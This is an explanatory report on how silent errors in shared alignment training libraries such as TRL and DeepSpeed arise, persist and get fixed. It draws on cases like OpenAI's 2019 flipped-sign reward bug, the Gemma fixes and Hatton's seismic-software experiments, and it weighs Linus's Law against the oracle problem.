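# How errors in shared alignment training code are found and corrected

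## How alignment training code is shared and how it goes wrong

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers then use alignment training to make it behave as they intend, using example answers, human preferences or automatic rewards. Much of the published research on this stage relies on a handful of open-source libraries. A researcher picks a library, sets some options and starts the run, so a mistake in the library affects the work of people who have never read the faulty code. Often the run still finishes and produces a usable model, but one that differs somewhat from the model the researcher meant to train. Studying these mistakes means asking how reliably people find them, how long they last, and whether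 fixes reach the results built on them, which are questions about software as much as about AI.

### One training step

The simplest form of alignment training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Suppose the prompt is "What is 12 times 12?" and the example answer is "Ten twelves make 120, two more make 24, so 144." The code joins the two texts and splits the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hugging Face, a company that maintains several of the libraries discussed in this report, describes these steps in *SFT Trainer*. The model has to predict the next token at each position, so the code shifts the sequence by one place to get the targets.

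Then comes the token mask. The developer wants the model to learn to answer, not to ask, so the code tells the loss function to skip the tokens of the prompt. It also skips the padding that brings short sequences up to the length of long ones. In Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* the marker for a skipped position is the number −100. For every token that remains, the code looks up the probability the model gave to the correct token and takes the negative logarithm. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.3. The loss is the average over the N answer tokens:

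L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yₜ | everything before yₜ)

The code computes a gradient from the loss, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change as each of the model's weights changes. A component called the optimizer then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This is one step, and a training run consists of hundreds or thousands of steps.

A full batch of examples rarely fits in a graphics processor's memory, so training code usually splits it into micro-batches, processes them one after another, and adds up their gradients before the optimizer makes a single update. This method is called gradient accumulation. In Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a list of settings for reproducing published methods, the recipe taken from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reaches a batch of 512 on one device by processing 4 examples at a time and accumulating 128 times.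 Done correctly, gradient accumulation gives the same result as processing the whole batch at once, but it is easy to get wrong. Of two such errors discussed later, one averages the micro-batches incorrectly, and the other, in a library called DeepSpeed, loses the gradients of all but the first micro-batch.

Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the example answer with the model's own attempts. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* divides a step of GRPO, a popular RL method, into generating answers, computing an advantage, estimating how far the model has drifted, and computing the loss. To compute the advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts at a question are right and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. RLHF Book's *Lecture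 4* computes the loss in two lines of code. The first multiplies the log-probability of each generated token by the mask and adds up the results. The second multiplies that sum by the advantage, averages over the answers and puts a minus sign in front. A third line computes the gradient. Because the optimizer lowers the loss, the minus sign makes good answers more probable. Without it, the code would still run without an error, but it would train the model towards its worst answers.

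The remaining part is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A model trained only to maximize reward may start producing strange text that happens to score well. The penalty grows as the model moves away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before RL began, and a coefficient β sets the penalty's weight.

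### The layers of shared code

Each of these operations is spread across several layers of software. PyTorch, a general library for computing with neural networks, is the bottom layer and calculates the gradients. Transformers supplies the model definitions, and DeepSpeed spreads training over many processors and saves memory. TRL, OpenRLHF, verl and Llama-Factory are built on top of these, and are the libraries that alignment researchers call directly. Papers and released models depend on them in turn.

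The stacks partly overlap. OpenRLHF builds on DeepSpeed and Transformers. TRL can use either DeepSpeed or FSDP, PyTorch's own tool for the same job. Llama-Factory uses TRL for some of its training methods. verl works with FSDP and with Megatron-LM, another system for large training runs, according to its PyPI page. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) point out in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that verl does not use DeepSpeed. An error in DeepSpeed can therefore affect users of OpenRLHF, TRL and Llama-Factory but not users of verl.

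The lower layers are widely used. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) reports more than 3 million installations of Transformers a day, and its *TRL v1.0* (2026) reports 3 million installations of TRL a month. According to a post on Hugging Face by one of TRL's maintainers, over 130,000 public models have been trained with it. DeepSpeed was downloaded about 1.29 million times in 30 days in November 2026, according to pepy.tech's *deepspeed* page.

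These numbers are a better measure of traffic than of how many people use the code. The DeepSpeed count includes repeated installs by automated test systems. OpenRLHF had only 3,600 downloads a month in a comparison that Hugging Face published in March 2026, but about 9,200 GitHub users had starred it, and many of them presumably copy the code directly from GitHub. Hugging Face acknowledges in the same post that most uses of TRL are private and that the projects depending on it are "largely invisible". Nobody can therefore list everyone who should be told about an error.

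Errors in shared training code spread when projects depend on the same code or copy it. The TRL maintainers noticed how strong this dependence was when a renamed argument or a changed default in their code broke other projects, such as Unsloth and Axolotl, that had built directly on it. A wrong calculation can reach those projects the same way without causing a visible failure. TRL's developers also deliberately repeat code between training methods, so that large parts of two of them match almost line for line, because they think plain repeated code is easier to read and change than a clever shared structure. They may well be right, but an error in one copy then has to be fixed in every copy.

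### Silent errors and their neighbours

A silent error is a mistake in code that causes no crash or warning but produces a plausible, wrong result. In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) similarly separate silent bugs, such as wrong outputs and wrong gradients, from crashes, error messages, endless hangs and memory faults, which a machine can recognise without knowing what the program is for. To catch a silent bug, a tester has to know the right answer, which depends on the function and its input. Zhang and colleagues sort silent bugs into nine kinds and find that eight have no fully general test.

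The exception is a wrong gradient, which a tester can detect by changing the inputs slightly and measuring how the output changes. But this check covers one function at a time, so it would miss a bug in a library that computes every gradient correctly and then drops some of them before they reach the optimizer.

Some differences between libraries are design choices rather than errors, even when they make a model worse. The DeepSeek-R1 recipe sets the KL coefficient β to 0.001, while the recipe for DAPO, a later RL method, sets it to 0, which removes the penalty. TRL offers several ways of averaging the RL loss because different papers argued for different ones. If a researcher sets β to 0.001 and the code ignores the setting, that is an error, although the resulting model could be identical to one that somebody else deliberately trained with no penalty. The two cases differ in intention,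 which is usually recorded only in a paper, a manual or a comment in the code.

Some problems are hard to classify as errors. RL libraries often generate answers with one program, built for speed, and train with another. Hugging Face notes that the two can assign significantly different probabilities to the same tokens, even with the same weights. Each program may be correct on its own, but the mathematics of the training step is based on the assumption that they agree. TRL now applies a correction by default when it generates answers this way.

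A poor choice of hyperparameters can lower a score even when the code has no errors. Hyperparameters are the settings a researcher chooses before the run, such as the batch size or the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Limozin and colleagues reran SFT on one model with the settings of an earlier paper, including a learning rate a tenth of their own, and the model averaged 48.3 on six benchmarks. With their own settings it averaged 53.8. When they trained the same model with better settings but on a library that contained two silent errors, the average was also 48.3, so the score alone could not show whether the settings or the code was at fault. A sceptical reader can question the learning rate because a paper normally reports it, but papers do not normally describe the inner workings of the library.

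A silent error goes through up to three stages: entry, discovery and correction. Entry is when the mistake goes into the code, often during a change meant to make the program faster or tidier. Discovery is the first correct report of the error, and the time to discovery is the time between entry and that report. Correction starts with a change to the code. The library's maintainers then have to publish a new version, users have to install it, other projects have to repair their copies, and someone has to decide whether old results need to be rerun. Installation alone can take years. DeepSpeed's newest version in November 2026 was 0.20.0, but the much older 0.15.1 still made up 8.4% of downloads over the preceding quarter, according to pepy.tech.

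It is hard to measure how long the middle stage lasts, because errors that nobody has found can't be counted. Zhang and colleagues provide partial evidence from a tool they built that takes the pattern of a known bug and looks for it in similar functions. The tool found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, one of the most widely used libraries in the field, and 74% of them had been there for more than three years. This doesn't show how long a typical silent bug lasts, because the tool could only find bugs that earlier users had missed, so the sample excluded those that were caught quickly.

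### The flipped sign of 2019

The best-known early case comes from OpenAI, before most of these libraries mattered. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were among the first to train a language model with RL on human judgments. They used GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters. In one task the model received a passage from a novel and had to continue it in a positive and happy way. Human labelers saw four continuations and picked the best, a second model (the reward model) learned to predict their choices, and RL then trained GPT-2 to score well with it. The quantity to maximise was

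R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

where x is the passage, y the continuation, r the predicted human judgment, π the model in training and ρ the original model. The second term is the KL penalty. It did a good deal of work. When the team left it out of a test run that used an automatic sentiment score, the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

A refactor, a reorganisation of code that should not change its behaviour, flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues write that a reversed reward would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. They describe the bug in words and do not print the faulty code, so the exact mechanism is partly a guess. One possibility is that the bug reversed the whole of R, giving −r + β log(π/ρ), which rewards the model for drifting away from normal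 language and ends in gibberish. A second flip, on the penalty alone, would turn this into −r − β log(π/ρ). Training would then push the model towards the lowest possible human rating while keeping it close to fluent English.

The instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if its tone was cheerful. Explicit text therefore received the lowest ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when continuing innocent passages. The paper described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

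The team was asleep when it happened and noticed only when training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the company's public summary, repeats the story and the team's suggested remedy, a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets any worker on the line halt production. With such a mechanism, any labeler could have stopped the run. The suggestion makes sense only if labelers were looking at the output during training, so it seems that the people best placed to raise the alarm had no way to do so.

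The case only partly fits the definition of a silent error. The program ran to its end without a warning, but no reader could have mistaken the result for happy prose. Someone only had to read a sample to discover the error, without a test or a second implementation. Most errors in training code are harder to notice. They weaken or distort the training signal without reversing it, so the model still writes sensible text and scores a few points lower than it should. The run at 48.3, for example, could easily have passed for an ordinary result. The 2019 code was also OpenAI's own, and neither account mentions any outside work that relied on the spoiled run. An error in a shared library may affect hundreds of runs before anyone looks.

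People disagree about what happens to errors that don't stop a training run. One view is that they get found because the code is open and has many users, so someone will eventually read the faulty line or notice its effects. Another is that they survive wide use, because a user whose run has finished has no reason to look for them. A third is that many survive but most of those do little harm, because training compensates for small errors, and an error shared by both sides of a comparison may not change the result.

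## The view that open code and many users expose errors

The belief that open code gets its errors corrected is older than any of these libraries. Its best-known statement comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, who wrote in the late 1990s about Linux, an operating system whose code anyone may read and change. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond argued that with enough testers and co-developers, almost every problem will be identified quickly and the fix will be obvious to someone. He shortened this to "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and named it Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux.

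Raymond argued against the usual practice of the time, in which a small team spent months searching its code for bugs before showing it to anyone. In 1991, by contrast, Torvalds sometimes released new versions of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, more than once a day. Users saw more bugs this way, but they also reported them sooner.

### From a fault to a fix

The argument starts with the different ways people use the code. A mistake may be in code that runs only with certain options, models or hardware, so the person who wrote it may never trigger the mistake. Raymond quotes a passing remark by the software engineer Fred Brooks that "more users find more bugs", and explains that each new user stresses the program in a different way. One user of TRL trains on very long answers, another spreads the run over eight processors, and a third sets an unusual KL penalty. Together,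 users try far more combinations than the maintainers could.

Someone then has to notice that something is wrong, and someone, not necessarily the same person, has to understand why. Raymond at first wrote that every problem would be transparent to somebody. Torvalds objected that one person usually finds a problem and another understands it, and added that "finding it is the bigger challenge". For example, a user who has read none of the library's code can report a strange loss curve, which an expert who has never run that configuration can then explain.

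Finding bugs also divides well among many people. If everyone on a project has to talk to everyone else, 10 people make 45 pairs and 100 people make 4,950, which is why adding programmers to a project can slow it down. People hunting for bugs mostly need to talk to whoever coordinates the project, and hardly ever to each other. They also select themselves, since anyone who sends in a working correction has used the software, learned how it works and cared enough to repair it.

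In the last step, the fix is published and everyone receives it. The page for Hugging Face's TRL library on the package index PyPI lists 17 releases from version 1.0.0 to version 1.12.0, all from 2026, and each could deliver corrections to every user. An outsider who corrects an error in TRL corrects it for everyone who updates, whereas a company with private training code has to find each of its errors itself. The page also still offers old versions, back to 0.0.1, so a project that requires one of them keeps its errors.

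A little arithmetic shows why the argument is attractive. Suppose that each of n users has the same small probability p of noticing an error and reporting it, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of them does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a thousand, 3,000 users give a 95% chance of a report, and the most popular training libraries probably have many more users than that. But if p is one in a million, the same 3,000 users give a 0.3% chance, and if p is zero, no number of users will produce a report. The users are also not really independent. Many start from the same example script and leave most settings at their defaults, so a thousand runs may test the library in only a few different ways.

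Raymond's evidence for the law was Linux. He argued that if the law were false, such a complex system with so many contributors should at some point have collapsed under undiscovered deep bugs. Instead, Linux machines ran for months or years without a restart. This is decent evidence about errors that crash a computer, but much weaker evidence about silent errors, because a kernel that occasionally returned a slightly wrong number could have run just as long.

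### Two errors that outsiders found

The view does have successes in training code, such as the Gemma corrections of March 2024. Gemma is a family of language models that Google released in February 2024 with downloadable weights. Other projects write their own versions of the code to run or train such a model, and these have to perform the same calculations as Google's. Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024), dated 6 March, lists eight problems that Daniel and Michael Han had found over the previous week. The Hans are brothers who at the time ran Unsloth, a project for faster fine-tuning, without revenue or funding. They started looking because the loss values didn't match.

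The clearest of the eight concerns the position of each token in the text, which Gemma represents using a calculation that starts with the token's position number. Google's code stored this as a whole number, but the version in Keras, another library for neural networks, converted it to bfloat16, a compact format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 8,000, bfloat16 can represent only every 32nd whole number, so positions 8190 and 8191 both became 8192 and the model treated the two tokens as having the same position. Unsloth found essentially the same mistake in Transformers, which TRL builds on. Neither mistake caused a crash, and short texts would have been affected much less because bfloat16 represents every whole number up to 256 exactly.

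Another problem involved GELU, a function that each layer of Gemma applies. It has an exact formula and an approximation that takes less compute. Some implementations used the exact formula, which looks like an improvement, but the Hans concluded that Gemma needed the approximation. A careful programmer could read the exact version many times without seeing the mistake, because the code is wrong only in that it differs from what Google had done.

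Not all eight were errors in code. One was a probable misprint in Google's technical report, about the marker that ends a speaker's turn. Another was a rule that every text must begin with a special opening marker. The brothers checked these partly with a knock-knock joke. With the opening marker, the model gave the expected reply, "Gemma who?", and without it, the model repeated "Knock knock."

All this happened quickly, about two weeks after the release, but the fixes took longer to spread. On 6 March, only Unsloth's own notebooks had the complete set. Version 4.38.2 of Transformers had the correction for token positions, but the Hans were still working on the one for GELU.

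The case supports Raymond on varied use and self-selected volunteers, but it is less clear that it supports him on the number of users. Many people were trying out Gemma in those two weeks, and the list came from two of them, who had a reason to compare numbers closely because their project involved rewriting models' calculations. Later that year, the same two drew attention to the averaging error in gradient accumulation. If the same few people keep finding the errors, the number of users greatly overstates how many people are looking closely enough to find them.

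A mistake in TRL's code for GRPO came to light in a different way. GRPO can generate a set of answers and then update the model several times from it. After the first update, the answers come from a slightly older version of the model than the one in training. The code corrects for this with an importance ratio for each token t:

wₜ = π(token t) / π_old(token t)

Here π is the probability under the current model and π_old the probability under the version that wrote the answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in its technical report on the model DeepSeek-V3.2, applied this ratio to the KL penalty as well. In Hugging Face's documentation the resulting estimate for one token is

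Dₜ = wₜ × (uₜ − log uₜ − 1), where uₜ = π_ref(token t) / π(token t)

and π_ref is the probability under the reference model. The part in brackets is the older estimate. Multiplying it by wₜ makes it right on average even though an older version of the model wrote the answers.

TRL also has an option, taken from a method called GSPO, that replaces the separate token ratios with their geometric mean, a single ratio for the whole answer. This is valid for the part of the loss that rewards good answers, but Bajaj (2026) reports in *Evaluation Blindness* that, with this option on, TRL also used the single ratio in the KL penalty, where each token should have had its own. Suppose an answer has three tokens with ratios 0.5, 1 and 2. Correct code halves the penalty on the first token and doubles it on the last. The geometric mean of the three ratios is 1, so the faulty code left all three penalties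 uncorrected.

According to Bajaj, the loss fell and the reward rose as expected, and no measurement during training revealed the error. A contributor found it by checking TRL's code against DeepSeek's published specification, and the fix went in as pull request 6594 (a pull request is a proposed change to a project's code). This history relies on Bajaj's account, which is imprecise in places. For example, Bajaj's formula divides by the reference model, while Hugging Face's divides by the version of the model that wrote the answer. But Hugging Face's documentation confirms that the KL penalty should use a separate ratio for each token.

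The error was less than a year old when somebody noticed it, since DeepSeek's correction appears to have entered TRL with version 0.26.0 in December 2025, judging by Hugging Face's *Releases*. It probably didn't affect many runs, although Bajaj says that nobody knows the number. To be affected, a run had to combine the whole-answer ratio, a KL penalty above zero and answers from an older version of the model. Hugging Face's settings for reproducing GSPO put the KL penalty at zero, so anyone who followed them would have avoided the error.

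This success came largely from openness and had little to do with the number of users. Someone found the error by reading two public documents, the code and the specification, and seeing that they disagreed, not by noticing a bad result. If DeepSeek had kept its formula private, the code would have looked reasonable to most readers, even with ten times as many users.

### Contributors, users and readers

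Researchers have tested Linus's Law most directly on security flaws, because public databases record them. In *Secure open source collaboration*, Meneely and Williams (2009) asked whether the law always holds or whether a project can have too many developers. They studied the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, a commercial edition for businesses. Meneely's 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, gives a fuller account and adds the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark.

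Meneely examined the 10,454 kernel files that 557 developers had changed in the 16 months before the release, and found that 284 later needed a fix for a security flaw. On average, 5.0 people had changed a flawed file and 2.2 had changed a file with no known flaw. Among files that nine or more people had changed, 44.4% were flawed, compared with 2.9% of the rest. The association had the same direction in PHP and Wireshark. Files that otherwise separate groups of developers had worked on were also more likely to have flaws, which suggests that coordination is part of the problem.

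These numbers look bad for Raymond, but I would not read them as a refutation, and the report's question needs a narrower reading.

Meneely counted people who changed a file, whereas the law is about people who use it, read it and report problems. Files that change often have more contributors and more mistakes. The flawed kernel files had been changed 14.2 times on average, and the others 4.0 times. When more people look at a file, they may also find more of its flaws, and the data include only flaws that have been found. The nine-developer group has only about 60 files and contains less than a tenth of the known flawed files. The study does undermine the simpler belief that code must be good because many people have worked on it.

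Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, is the standard example of an error in software with many users and few readers. OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. To check that a connection was alive, one computer could send another a short message and state its length, and the other would send the message back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length, so an attacker could send a few characters, give the length as 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. The flaw became public in April 2014. *Are All Bugs Shallow?*, a post by the software security company Mend, points out that it had gone undetected for at least two years despite OpenSSL's wide use.

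Mend's post defends Linus's Law and blames the way open-source projects are maintained. This is partly right, since OpenSSL had only one full-time developer at the time. But if the law holds only where enough people actually read the code, the number of people who install a library is weak evidence of its safety. Ordinary use of OpenSSL could not have revealed Heartbleed anyway, because a computer that states the correct length for its message gets the correct reply, so millions of users ran the faulty code without triggering the fault.

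Two years may not be unusual. GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, found that flaws in open-source programs go undetected for four years on average, according to a summary by the law firm Nixon Peabody, *open source software development does not ensure quick security fixes* (2020). About 83% of the flaws were not malicious. The average covers only flaws that somebody eventually found. Security flaws are harder to stumble upon than errors in training code, since triggering them often takes a hostile input, but companies pay people to look for them, and few people are paid to look for errors in a loss function.

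### Software in retracted articles

If openness exposes errors, we might expect research that uses open software to hold up better. Schindler, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Retracted articles use less free and open-source software and cite it worse*, looked at the software named in 1,924 retraction notices and 3,271 retracted articles. They compared the retracted articles with others in the same broad groups of publication year, scientific field and journal rank. The retracted articles used less free and open-source software and, when they did use it, followed the guidelines for citing it less often. Some of the retractions came from errors in software or misuse of it.

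This is a correlation, and carefulness alone could explain it. A research group that writes its analysis in open tools and cites them properly may also keep better records and check its results more often. Journals retract articles for many reasons, including fraud, and a dishonest author has a motive to choose tools that leave less for others to inspect. The software named in an article also only roughly matches the software its authors used, and careless authors probably name less of it.

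Retractions are also an awkward measure of error, because someone has to discover a mistake before a journal can retract the article. If open code made mistakes easier to find, articles that relied on it could have more retractions than equally faulty articles that relied on closed code. Schindler and colleagues instead found fewer retractions among articles that used open software. This fits the idea that open software prevents errors, but it fits equally well with differences between the people who choose it. The comparison is also of limited use for alignment research, where most published work already uses open libraries and the useful question is which errors get through when everybody's code is open.

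### What a user has to be able to see

In both successes, someone had a correct answer to compare the code with. The Han brothers had Google's own code and a loss that looked wrong, and TRL's contributor had DeepSeek's formula. Even the reversed reward at OpenAI in 2019 fits, since anyone who read the output knew it was not what the team had asked for. In the formula above, p was well above zero for each of these people, and a few of them were enough to find the error.

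Most users of a training library, by contrast, are training a new model on new data. They don't know what score a correct library would have produced, and finding out is often the purpose of the run. If the score is poor, they will suspect their data or settings before they suspect a library that thousands of others use without complaint. They can read the code, but that helps only if they know what it should calculate.

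The view therefore holds only if at least one user can recognise a wrong result or will compare the code with a reliable description of what it should do. A popular method with a published formula and several independent implementations will probably have such a user before long. A new method with one implementation and no known score for comparison may have thousands of users, none of whom could recognise a wrong result.

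## The view that errors which stop nothing survive wide use

Scientists had this problem with their own software long before anyone fine-tuned a language model. It is called the oracle problem, and the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described it in 1982. To test a program, a tester needs an oracle, which is some way of deciding whether the output is right. Anyone can check whether a program has put a list of names in alphabetical order, but scientists write many programs because they don't know the answer.

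Developers find most of the errors that crash a program or produce absurd results, usually before release. On this view, the remaining errors survive wide use because they tend to give reasonable-looking results, so users have no cause to complain. A thousand more satisfied users make the program look more trustworthy, although none of them has checked it.

*Assessing climate model software quality* (Pipitone and Easterbrook, 2012) describes a related difficulty called the tolerance problem. Every simulation contains some inaccuracy that its developers accept, such as rounding or a simplified equation, and a mistake that shifts the output by less than that is very hard to detect. The same problem arises in training because two runs that differ only in their random seed (the number that fixes chance choices such as the order of the examples) usually end with slightly different scores. A bug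 that lowers the score by half a point can therefore be mistaken for chance variation.

### Nine programs and one dataset

Weyuker discussed getting around the oracle problem by having someone else write a second program from the same specification and comparing the results. Scientists rarely do this because it doubles the work, but the oil industry had done it by accident.

Oil companies look for deposits by sending sound into the sea floor and recording the echoes, which software turns into a picture of the rock. In the early 1990s, rival companies wrote this software and kept their code secret, so each had its own version of the same published mathematics. Les Hatton and Andy Roberts persuaded nine of them to process the same data, in an experiment that Hatton (1997) describes in *The T-Experiments*. Each package had about 750,000 lines of code, of which the test used perhaps 150,000.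 The data went through 14 published algorithms, and a 46-page document fixed their order and every setting. Hatton and Roberts compared the packages' results after each step.

After the first step, which only read the data from tape and converted its format, the packages agreed to within about 0.001%, the limit of their arithmetic. Even at this step, two packages had subtle errors, which their developers later confirmed. Agreement then got steadily worse. On Hatton's measure, a person looking at the pictures could see differences of about 5%. By the stage when a geologist would start interpreting the pictures, the spread was around 100%. The packages began with six significant figures in common and ended with one, while some of the geologists' deductions needed two or three. In *How accurate is scientific software?*, Hatton and Roberts estimate that disagreement grew by about 1% for every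 4,000 lines of code.

All nine pictures looked like real geology, but they supported different conclusions about where the oil might be. Hatton notes that a company could drill a 20-million-dollar well in the wrong place as a result.

Disagreement doesn't prove error, since two programmers can make different and equally defensible choices. Hatton replies that when he and others moved a single package between machines and compilers, its results still agreed to four significant figures, so hardware explains little of the loss. He and Roberts also took several of the discrepancies back to the developers. Each time, the developers found a fault that had been there for some time, and correcting it removed the discrepancy. This is strong evidence about those cases, but there were only a few, so nobody knows how much of the final spread came from mistakes. Some of it probably came from choices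 that even 46 pages had left open. For another 20 algorithms, which the companies had partly designed themselves, the disagreement was two to seven times worse.

All of the companies had a quality system and a written testing policy, and their customers used the software every day. No single package consistently disagreed with the others, so replacing the worst one would not have solved the problem.

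The experiment also complicates the view that openness exposes errors. It was possible only because the companies had refused to share their code. Hatton complains that scientists tend to swap code instead of checking it independently. When a research field shares one open library, anyone can read it, but there may be no second version to compare it with.

### Old errors and faults per thousand lines

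Hatton also examined scientific and engineering code without running it, using automatic tools that search for misuses of a programming language, such as reading a variable before giving it a value. The sample contained 55 packages with 3.3 million lines of Fortran and 68 packages with 1.9 million lines of C, from about 40 fields including nuclear engineering, medicine and aerospace. All the code was in regular use, and some was 20 years old.

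Hatton concluded that the Fortran code had about 12 serious faults per 1,000 executable lines and the C code about 8. The figure for C is uncertain, because a table in the same paper gives one serious fault per 205 lines, or about 5 per 1,000. Fault rates did not clearly differ by field or by whether lives depended on the code. One nuclear engineering package had 140 faults per 1,000 lines, weighted by severity, and Hatton called it "a very expensive random number generator".

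A serious fault here is one that experienced programmers thought likely to cause a serious problem in some environment, though it may never have done so. Hatton says more experiments are needed to know how closely these faults correspond to wrong results, although indirect evidence suggested a strong connection. But he estimated that such tools could catch at most about 40% of software failures. They can't detect a program that correctly implements the wrong formula.

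Some errors have survived for a long time in popular tools. *Rampant software errors may undermine scientific results* (Soergel, 2015) reports that biologists took 15 years to notice a miscalculation in BLOSUM62, a table they use to judge how similar two proteins are. (The letter reporting the error was titled "BLOSUM62 miscalculations improve search performance".) A public list called *errors due to research software* has more examples. 3dClustSim, a program for analysing brain scans, contained an error that made findings look more significant than they were, and it lasted 15 years before researchers discovered it while testing three packages. Chemists used a set of scripts that relied on the computer listing files in sorted order, which Windows did but Linux and macOS did not, so the same data could give different answers on different machines. These cases show that wide use doesn't guarantee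 discovery, but they don't show how often errors last this long.

### Soergel's formula

David Soergel, a computer scientist who worked on biological data, tried to estimate how often software errors make published results wrong. His formula multiplies five factors:

errors affecting a run = lines of code × errors per line × share of the code that runs × share of errors that change the result meaningfully × share of wrong results that look plausible

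He worked through two cases. The first is an ordinary biological analysis with 100,000 lines of code and 10 errors per 1,000 lines. A fifth of the code runs, a tenth of the errors matter, and a tenth of the wrong results look plausible. This gives

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2

Soergel's conclusion that the result is almost certainly wrong is a little too strong. If errors occur independently, an average of m errors per run gives a probability of 1 − e⁻ᵐ that there is at least one, which is 86% for m = 2. His other case is a carefully tested program of 1,000 lines that contains one error, and every line runs. He again assumes that a tenth of errors matter, but that half of the wrong results look plausible, because testing has already removed most of the errors with implausible results. These assumptions give a 5% chance of a wrong result that looks plausible.

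Soergel rightly calls his inputs "rank speculation", though he has some basis for the error rate. He cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of delivered code, and says that even the most careful companies rarely get below one. He gives arguments but no measurements for the last two factors. One argument is that software is brittle. If a chemist measures a reagent slightly wrong, the result is usually only slightly wrong, whereas a program that misaligns two columns of data by one row can produce pure noise. The other is the selection argument from the start of this section, that testing removes only the errors people can see.

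The selection argument is the more convincing of the two. The claim about brittleness is true of some errors, but *Low defect density implies climate code less, not more, reliable*, a 2012 post on the blog Shape of Code, argues that software is remarkably tolerant of faults. It retells Hatton's story about a weather model with a fault so serious that its answers should have been completely wrong, but weren't.

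### Coding errors in published papers

Since Soergel wrote, researchers have checked the code behind many published papers. In the largest such effort by human readers, reported in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur et al., 2026), independent teams checked 110 papers from 12 leading journals that require authors to share their data and code. They found coding errors in about 25% of the papers, not counting minor problems such as missing packages. Some papers had several errors, though not every error affected a paper's conclusions. The worst included large numbers of duplicated observations and a treatment variable mislabeled for many or all observations.

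The teams could nevertheless reproduce the published results of 85% of the papers by running the original code. Rerunning code that contains a silent error produces the same wrong number. To find the error, someone has to read the code or rewrite it from scratch. In 23 cases, a team rewrote an analysis in different software. The results differed in 13 of those cases, and the differences were major in three.

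The sample was not random, but only 3.6% of teams said they had chosen a paper because they doubted its main results. Brodeur et al. think the 25% figure is probably too low, because teams will have missed some errors and many authors hadn't shared the code that prepared their data.

Psychology looks no better. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 64 articles from one leading journal, with coding errors in 43.3%. Counting mistakes in reported statistics as well, about 63% had some problem. Most of these had only minor problems, but 40.5% of them, about a quarter of all the articles, had at least one that could affect the estimates or their interpretation.

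AI has made it possible to check far more papers. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language model over 4,452 sets of code and data from five economics journals and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. A discrepancy is any mismatch between the calculation and the publication, and a misprint in an appendix could count, so the 78% isn't an error rate that can be compared with the 25%.

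These studies support part of the view. The journals had made the code public, and the errors stayed in it until somebody organised people or machines to look for them. But most of this code had hardly any users apart from its authors, so the studies are better evidence about unread code than about widely used code. The shortage of readers may also be temporary. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) found that the share of errors AI models detected in tests on policy papers rose from around 30% to 99% in about 18 months, at least when a paper contained a single error.

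The 25% figure also implies a rough error rate per line. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) reports that the code behind 48 papers in economics and political science averages 5,599 lines. If a quarter of such papers contain one error each, that is one error per 22,000 lines, or about 0.045 per 1,000. Soergel's most optimistic rate is more than 20 times higher. The teams must have missed some errors, but Soergel's rate also includes faults that would make no difference to a paper.

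### An estimate for a 10,000-line trainer

The same kind of calculation works for a training library. Suppose the code for one training method, including everything it calls within the library, has 10,000 lines. The table gives a low and a high value for each of the other factors, combining Soergel's last two into one. The last column shows the expected number of silent errors affecting a run when that factor is high and the others are low.

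| Factor | Low | High | Expected errors if only this is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 lines | 1 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Share of the code that runs | 20% | 60% | 0.006 |
| Share of errors that change the result and still look plausible | 0.1% | 5% | 0.1 |

With every factor low, the calculation is

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.002

so about one kind of run in 500 would contain an error that matters. With every factor high, it is

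10,000 × 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 3

which means a 95% chance of at least one. A range from 0.2% to 95% is close to no answer at all.

The estimate depends most on the share of errors that change the result. Raising that share from 0.1% to 5% multiplies the estimate by 50, compared with 10 for the range of error rates and 3 for the range in the share of code that runs. The range is wide because nobody has measured this share for training code. The 5% comes from Soergel's carefully tested program, and the 0.1% is a guess at how low the share could plausibly be. With Soergel's own values, 1% and 5%, the share would change the estimate only by a factor of 5, and the error rate would matter more. To settle the question, someone would therefore have to test what each of a set of known errors does to a trained model, since counting the lines or searching better for faults would not be enough.

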